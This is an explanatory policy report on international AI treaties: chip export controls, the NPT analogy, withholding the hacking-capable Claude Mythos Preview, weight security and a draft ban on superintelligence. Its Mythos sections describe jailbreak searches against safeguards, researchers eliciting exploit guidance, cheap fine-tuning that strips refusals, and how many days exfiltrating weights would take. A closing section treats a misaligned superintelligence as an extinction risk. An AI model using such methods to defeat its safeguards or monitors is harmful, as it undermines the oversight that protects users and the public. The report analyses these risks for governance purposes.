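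A state seems clearly to gain more than it loses by warning the other side of an incident that can cross the border, because the other side will probably notice the damage anyway and the warning mainly affects how it reacts. When an incident stays inside one company, the other side might never find out, and the state that sends a warning gives away more than it gets. If a treaty required states to report these incidents, they would mostly not do so.

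### Cheap to accept, hard to check

A duty to warn places very little burden on a state. No company has to delay a model or admit an inspector, and the government needs only an office, a few experts and a reporting rule for its companies. The government also decides what each notice contains. This is probably why a US administration that opposes strict rules could propose the channel.

Compliance is hard to check because, from the outside, a state that hides an incident looks the same as a state that had none. The nuclear convention partly avoids this problem because a large release of radiation sets off detectors in other countries, as it did in Sweden. The theft of a model's weights produces no such signal abroad, so the other party would have to learn of it from an employee, a spy or the thief. It would then have to show that the government had also known about the theft.

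The parties could check the procedures more easily. Each could see whether the other had passed a law requiring companies to report incidents, and whether someone answered the daily test call. The American and Soviet operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour. If a concealed incident later came to light, the other party could ask when the company had told its government, but could not confirm the answer without access to the company's records.

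Even full compliance would have a limited effect. Abiri points out that an incident notice comes only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two governments next to discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

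## The Secure Chips Agreement and limits on who gets AI chips

States that want to act before an incident could agree on who may have the equipment to build frontier AI. The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and two researchers have proposed treating advanced AI chips much as it treats nuclear material.

### The bargain of 1968

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet that definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

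UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out the bargain in four parts. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Other states promise not to make or accept them, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it must do so. All parties must also "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

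Exporters have a further duty, which the chip proposals copy. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well at limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 within about a decade. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. South Africa dismantled its few bombs and joined in 1991. Alliances and cost also kept states from building weapons, so the treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low. Inspectors also missed a secret programme in Iraq, which had joined the treaty, until after the 1991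 Gulf War.

The record on disarmament is worse. The nine nuclear-armed states hold about 12,187 weapons, far fewer than the roughly 70,000 of the mid-1980s, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its duty to disarm. In May, the NPT's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the five were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises regardless (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Non-nuclear states have had little leverage since 1995, when the parties extended the NPT indefinitely.

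### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The only founding members it needs are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the supply of advanced AI chips. Including Taiwan in a formal treaty would be difficult because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under a special arrangement, and an AI agreement would need something similar.

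A member's main duties would be to regulate its own frontier developers to an agreed standard, track its most advanced AI chips, and refuse to export them in large quantities to any state that had not been found compliant. Members also could not use their own chips for excessively risky training runs.

A state outside the agreement could still buy nearly every other kind of chip. Belfield and co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A state whose application was refused could apply again after changing its rules.

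An International AI Agency (IAIA) would set safeguards for frontier AI, monitor compliance, decide who was compliant and help spread AI's benefits. It would look at individual companies and data centers, as the IAEA looks at individual nuclear plants, whereas the IAIO proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify states. Belfield expects the agency to come before the chips agreement, based on the precedent of the IAEA, which was founded in 1957, a decade before the NPT.

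Suppose a Gulf state wants 100,000 of the newest chips. It would first pass a law requiring developers to submit a risk assessment before any very large training run, protect their model weights and admit independent testers. The agency would check that the law worked in practice, and members would then allow the sale. If the agency later found an undeclared training run, members would stop further shipments. The chips already delivered would keep working, but Belfield argues that they would soon be out of date, so a state could not protect itself for long by stockpiling.

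Belfield expects supplier states to support this because none would want to supply chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules, as a tax haven attracts money. Other states would join to keep their access to chips.

China's position is less clear. Belfield responds to the objection that the agreement would antagonise China by noting that current controls deny it advanced chips, while the agreement would offer a way to regain access. But Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of espionage. China could then regain access only if the agency also inspected non-members, as the IAEA does in Taiwan, and China accepted inspectors from an agency in which it had no vote.

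### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives benefit sharing a larger role. The name refers to President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes three linked commitments.

Members would regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards. The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, and national law would govern models without dangerous capabilities. The states that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Members would also coordinate to keep high-risk AI from non-members by controlling access to chips, and perhaps to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

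An intergovernmental body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts and other members would check compliance, and the most influential states would add what their intelligence services found. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

| | NPT | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
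| What suppliers control | Nuclear material and equipment | State-of-the-art AI chips | Chips, and perhaps cloud computing and model weights |
| What suppliers promise about themselves | To negotiate disarmament | To regulate their own developers | To regulate their own developers |
| What other members get | Help with peaceful nuclear energy | Chips, and help through the agency | Benefits that richer members must provide |
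| Place of the main rival | The Soviet Union helped draft it | China probably outside | China's membership left open |

O'Keefe warns that a state could accept the benefits and then leave. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, is a precedent, although India was never a party to the NPT. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Giving a state access to a model that runs in another member's data center is safer than giving it chips or weights, because the provider can end that access, though this also makes it less valuable to the state receiving it.

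### Why chips can be controlled, and where uranium differs

AI chips are unusually easy to restrict because so few companies can make them. O'Keefe writes that TSMC in Taiwan makes 90% of advanced AI chips and that ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of a machine needed to produce them. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the goods on the international control list for nuclear exports.

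The chips are also objects that officials can count. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them, along with buildings and a large power supply, and would have trouble hiding all that.

AI chips resemble uranium much less in how they are used. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, so an inspector can measure the difference. The same AI chip can train a model that designs medicines or one that breaks into banks. Denying a country chips therefore prevents far more legitimate activity than denying it weapons-grade uranium. O'Keefe calls this the most glaring flaw in the analogy.

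People can also use chips without possessing them, by renting computing power in another country. Once a model exists, anyone with its weights can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls as methods improve, as the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with Grok 3 showed, whereas the laws of physics fix roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the case for the scheme. A limit on chips can delay a capability but is unlikely to keep a determined state from it permanently.

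The Secure Chips Agreement also differs from the NPT in its politics. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. The Secure Chips Agreement is closer to the Baruch Plan in this respect, because it would begin with the suppliers on one side of a rivalry.

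### American export controls since 2022

The United States already restricts who gets AI chips, without a treaty or a promise of anything in return. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. It widened the controls a year later, partly to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which explicitly ranked countries by their access to AI chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none, and most of the world was in a middle group. Turkel argues in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies, and mentions the reaction of Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania,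 all NATO members. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The United States has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider sales to China case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Then, on 19 November, a new rule on renting chips took effect. Its stated purpose is to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

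The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, or in another arms-embargoed country or Macau, or owned by a parent there. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so

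1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 760 of them would take about six months to repeat the training of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than ten years. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs. It counts linked data centers together so that a company cannot divide the work among several sites.

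Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

Other governments can't rely much on these controls, which have had four major changes in two years. Such changes would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that promised chips in return for good conduct. Trade diplomacy also affects the controls. Trump suggested in November that the commerce secretary might have delayed action against one suspected smuggler to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.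 Under an agreement like Belfield's, both countries would have consented to common rules.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls appear to have left China short of computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

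The November rule seems to have increased the pressure. Moonshot warned that its release cycle could double if it lost all its overseas computing, which has not happened yet. Z.ai has already delayed its GLM-5.5 model, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). But at the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against other companies training on their models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also describes the two measures together, and nobody can yet say how much of the delay comes from the chip limits.

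Smuggling has reduced the effect of export controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is enough for a very large training cluster, and it casts doubt on Belfield's view that diversion is small and insignificant. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is under criminal investigation in the United States on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rules themselves may also have had a gap. Quartz (2026) reports on whether Chinese companies obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences.

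The controls have also given China a strong reason to replace American chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier for a new chip than training a frontier model. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia's. Huawei, however, has trained large models of its own on Ascend chips.

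The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, since their best models are only about four to eight months behind. The controls have done little for safety practices in China, because a Chinese company that tests its models more carefully doesn't get any more chips. A conditional agreement could change that, but only while China still needs foreign chips. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China is admitted.

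### What other states would want in return

Most countries have no frontier developer and little prospect of one. They would give up little today by promising not to acquire the means to build frontier AI, but they could give up a great deal if AI becomes the basis of economic growth. They would reasonably want something in return.

O'Keefe suggests that each country could choose from a menu of benefits, including cheaper access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for its own experts, and cash. The recipient countries should lead in deciding what is on the menu. According to Belfield, France's national AI commission proposed two related measures in 2024, a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries.

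Reserved computing would benefit poorer members while adding very little to the risk of proliferation. If the owner of a data center with 100,000 chips had to set aside 1% for them, those 1,000 chips could run existing models for hospitals, schools and farmers. But a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight years on those chips.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) makes a similar proposal for a different reason. It recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A government that is offered these applications might notice that they would keep it dependent on American companies, which could raise prices or cut it off. Guaranteeing access for a fixed number of years would therefore matter as much as the amount of access offered.

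Belfield points out that many benefit-sharing agreements are deals in which poorer countries supply something richer ones want. Under the biodiversity treaties, they supply genetic resources. For AI, they might offer training data, or help preventing misuse on their territory that could harm richer countries. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them. Competition from China may give them more, since the World AI Cooperation Organization plans to offer training and encourage open-source models.

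The IAEA's programme of technical help relies largely on voluntary contributions, and O'Keefe writes that some in the Global South think such programmes have fallen short of their aims. A chips agreement should therefore avoid vague promises and state how much computing or money the richer members owe each year, which would make benefit sharing a duty of result.

### The charge of hierarchy

China rejects the idea that one group of states may decide who gets the means to develop AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and it opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. When Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, he warned that AI could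 become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

Many developing countries share the objection. At their 2023 summit in Havana, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 countries, rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. They also have the NPT in mind. Jaswant Singh, soon to become India's foreign minister, called the nuclear order "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. In this view, the first countries to build nuclear weapons turned their lead into a legal privilege and broke their promise to give it up.

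*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) adds a practical argument in response to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to share chips among themselves and restrict them for adversaries. Ryan argues that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people both inside and outside the coalition. Poorer countries with weak health systems and cyber defences are among the most exposed, but under Amodei's plan they would only receive whatever benefits the coalition chose to share. They are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing, and the coalition would have trouble checking for dangers in countries it had excluded. Ryan wants a UN process on verification and a certifying body that is broader than any one coalition.

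Belfield mainly replies that the hierarchy already exists. American controls affect the whole world market and have support from both parties in Congress, so the realistic choice is whether the restrictions give states a way to become exempt. Belfield's scheme is also more open than the NPT in one respect. The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a bomb before 1967, a condition no other state can now meet, while any state could in principle qualify for chips by passing a law.

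That reply works only if the suppliers meet the same conditions. The United States does not meet them now, because it has no federal power to halt a training run. If the founders exempted themselves, China's description of the agreement would be accurate. The founders could rebut that description by submitting to the agency's examination before refusing chips to anyone else, and by agreeing to lose access to new chips if they failed. This would be more demanding than the NPT's duty to negotiate in good faith, under which five states have kept their nuclear weapons for more than half a century.

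## Claude Mythos Preview and pledges to withhold dangerous models

Limits on chips slow the building of new models but do little about existing ones. States could also agree to keep the most dangerous existing models from spreading. Anthropic tried this on its own in April 2026, when it built a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to sell it to the public.

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg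 that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

Under Project Glasswing, eleven outside partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. They were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. The aim was to repair as much software as possible before attackers had a similar model.

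The partners used the model over the internet without needing a copy of its weights. Unlike a bomb, which is useful only to whoever holds it, a model can be used by people on another continent without leaving its data center. Non-proliferation rules for models therefore have to cover both who holds the weights and who may use the model remotely.

### How far ahead the model was

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one score. On that score, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

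Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Attackers also have to find flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at that. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also jumped, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A treaty that restricted models able to find flaws would therefore cover many older models, while a rule about building exploits would come closer to singling out Mythos Preview.

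Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 is the version for Glasswing partners, with the hacking safeguards lifted. Separate AI systems monitor requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, along with apparent attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training on its answers. They did this in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that switches off the safeguards for a whole range of harmful tasks. They found none, though UK AISI had made progress towards one.

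OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Protecting the weights from theft

Anthropic and OpenAI made these choices themselves, and a competitor could choose differently. A state could make the choice for all its companies with four separate pledges: to require developers to protect weights from theft, to bar them from transferring models to named recipients, to hold back dangerous findings, and to forbid anyone to publish the weights of models above a capability threshold.

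Theft would defeat the other three. The American think tank RAND (2024) pointed out that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief avoids the training cost and can use the model without monitoring. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

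| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At the lower levels, a developer mostly needs careful ordinary security, such as keeping the weights on a few monitored systems that few employees can reach. The higher levels call for physical limits. For example, a developer can restrict how much data leaves the building. A model with 10¹² parameters stored at one byte each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. Through a connection limited to a million bits per second, a thief would need

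8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about three months, to get it all out. But a company that serves the public needs a faster connection. If it sends out a million tokens per second at about four bytes each, a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers would need only three days.

RAND's levels have since come into common use in the field. Google DeepMind used them in its safety framework of February 2025, which recommended roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data, and that its new protections did not aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5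 into detailed requirements for data centers. No leading developer appears to have shown publicly that it meets those requirements.

A treaty could require security level 3 for all frontier models and set a date for level 5 for models that can build exploits as well as Mythos Preview can. Governments would find this the easiest of the four pledges to accept, because each already wants its own companies to be secure. Compliance would be hard to check, because an inspector who learns how a data center is defended also learns how to steal from it. The parties could also promise not to steal each other's model weights. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to hack companies for commercial gain, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

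Even perfect protection of a model's weights leaves the know-how used to train it exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some training methods.

### Forbidding transfer to named recipients

The United States tried a ban on transfer three days after Fable 5 went on sale. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

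The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

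The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to treat a model as a controlled technology and remote use of it as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

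A treaty would have to specify whether "transfer" includes remote use. A workable rule might keep the weights of the most dangerous models inside the party's territory, let only vetted organisations use those models without safeguards, and leave the safeguarded versions on general sale. Vetting organisations is slow but possible, as Glasswing showed, whereas a company with millions of users can't quickly verify everyone's nationality. The parties would also need an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners are drafting one that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right.

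### Holding back dangerous findings

A model can also produce knowledge that is dangerous even if the model itself is withheld. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication mainly helped other researchers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at such attacks, because the world was just choosing its next generation of encryption.

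On 2 December, the NSA, which breaks codes and protects sensitive US government networks, and two other agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models. Both had told the US government first and are not publishing their methods. They are moving their own systems to newer encryption standards without these weaknesses by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

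Secrecy about a danger prevents people from judging how serious it is. The day after the agencies' warning, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the NSA had told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Other organisations had to decide how fast to move without knowing which of their systems were weak.

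A withheld finding may not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a third could well do the same. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Withholding a finding makes sense as a way to allow time for repairs, so a treaty should set a date by which the finder must either publish it or explain the delay to the other parties.

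A rival would also worry that the US government might use the weaknesses to read its messages before anyone fixed them. A pledge to withhold findings should include a promise not to exploit them, though no outsider could verify that promise. Dates are easier to verify. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it published cryptographic hashes of flaws that were still unfixed. A hash is a short code computed from a document that doesn't reveal the text. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed when the hash was published. A government could publish hashes of the findings it withholds, and the other parties could later see how long it had kept them secret.

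### Forbidding open release, and how much time it buys

Someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. Filters like Fable 5's work only because Anthropic runs the model. A limit on open release should therefore depend on what a model can do with its safeguards removed. One possible test is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A limit of 25 steps would let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps. It would bar open release of the best American models, which averaged 28.5, but their developers already keep them closed.

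China would give up more than the United States, because its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. It would also have to act soon, since those companies are only months behind.

Withholding buys the time until someone publishes an equally capable model. In June 2026 the leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind in hacking, by UK AISI's measurements. Counting from April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would then arrive between August and November 2026. But a model four to seven months behind in June matched the closed models of the previous winter, before Mythos Preview jumped about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models keep to the old trend, they need those seven months as well:

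7 + 4 = 11 months, and 7 + 7 = 14 months.

The open equivalent would then arrive between March and June 2027. With Epoch AI's wider range of 3 to 13 months for the jump, the estimate would be 7 to 20 months.

There is evidence for both estimates. A Chinese model reportedly matched an American one in September, after five months. The American model was very probably Mythos Preview, which supports the earlier date. Kimi K3's failure to fully exploit any of the known Chrome flaws supports the later one. Withholding a model probably delays many kinds of attack by about five months and the hardest by a year or somewhat more.

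Even five months is valuable if defenders use the time to repair flaws, because whoever gets the next model can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired. Large software companies can repair much of their code in that time, but hospitals and water companies often install updates late. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

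### The case for open weights and the problem of recall

Open-weight models let outsiders check developers' claims. Anyone with the weights can study a model's internal activity and test it for as long as they like, without the company's permission. Without the weights, Epoch AI had to assess Mythos Preview from published scores and reports from Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also earns money from closed models, so outsiders have good reason to want independent evidence when it calls a model too dangerous to release.

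For poorer countries, open weights may be the only way to run advanced AI themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Most countries can't train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it to their language and laws. A hospital that does this can also keep its patients' data to itself, an advantage that NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, recognised in its report on open weights. In June, businesses around the world lost Fable 5 in an evening because of a letter from a government that most of them have no say in. That order strengthened the argument for open weights, because nobody can cut off a model that way when people run it on their own computers.

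Gomes also argues that restriction can make AI less safe. People who cannot get a model openly turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers with looser rules, or tools their employer has banned, and the authorities then see less of what they do. Closed models can also have their safeguards removed. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. If small open models can already recognise some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, as the security startup AISLE claims, a ban mainly keeps the model from defenders outside the 50 or so organisations that Anthropic chose.

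The strongest reply is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. RAND noted in 2024 that after such a release, there is no value in securing any particular copy. When the US government thought it had found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic switched the model off the same day, trained a better filter and restored access in under three weeks. The alarm was probably exaggerated, but if it had been justified, the same steps would have contained the danger. They would have been impossible with an open-weight model. OpenAI can also monitor or close its retraining service. NTIA's report suggests that officials could ask data centers to stop running a very large open model, but people could still run it on their own hardware.

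Gomes would prefer to make openness safer with chips that can prove what they are running, but acknowledges that the older chips already in use are a problem. Until such chips are common, users lose some months of benefits if a model is wrongly restricted, while attackers can keep using a wrongly released model permanently. That favours caution for the few models that are far ahead in building exploits or weapons, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban or a low threshold for restricting models.

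Gomes objects to restriction without "governed alternatives", and a treaty could supply some. A party could promise to delay open release of a model above the threshold for twelve months, roughly as long as withholding seems to delay the hardest attacks. Researchers and poorer states would get guaranteed access to a hosted version in the meantime. The delay would end automatically unless testers showed the danger remained, so a government could not extend it just to protect its own companies' sales.

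## The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, proposed a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains their draft. States would stop development well before a dangerous model exists, whereas a company's pledge to withhold such a model takes effect only after the company has built it. The researchers believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want, and that a misaligned superintelligence could well cause human extinction.

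The paper proposing this agreement acknowledges that governments have no will to sign such a treaty today and offers the text as a goal to work towards. The agreement's fifteen articles set figures for training runs, chips and deadlines. These figures are best guesses, but they make it possible to calculate the treaty's effects.

### The ban and its thresholds

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The text defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the parties would presume that anyone who develops AI above the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

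Each party would have to ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would first have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

Companies could keep running their existing models, but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to each. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, even above the upper limit, for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

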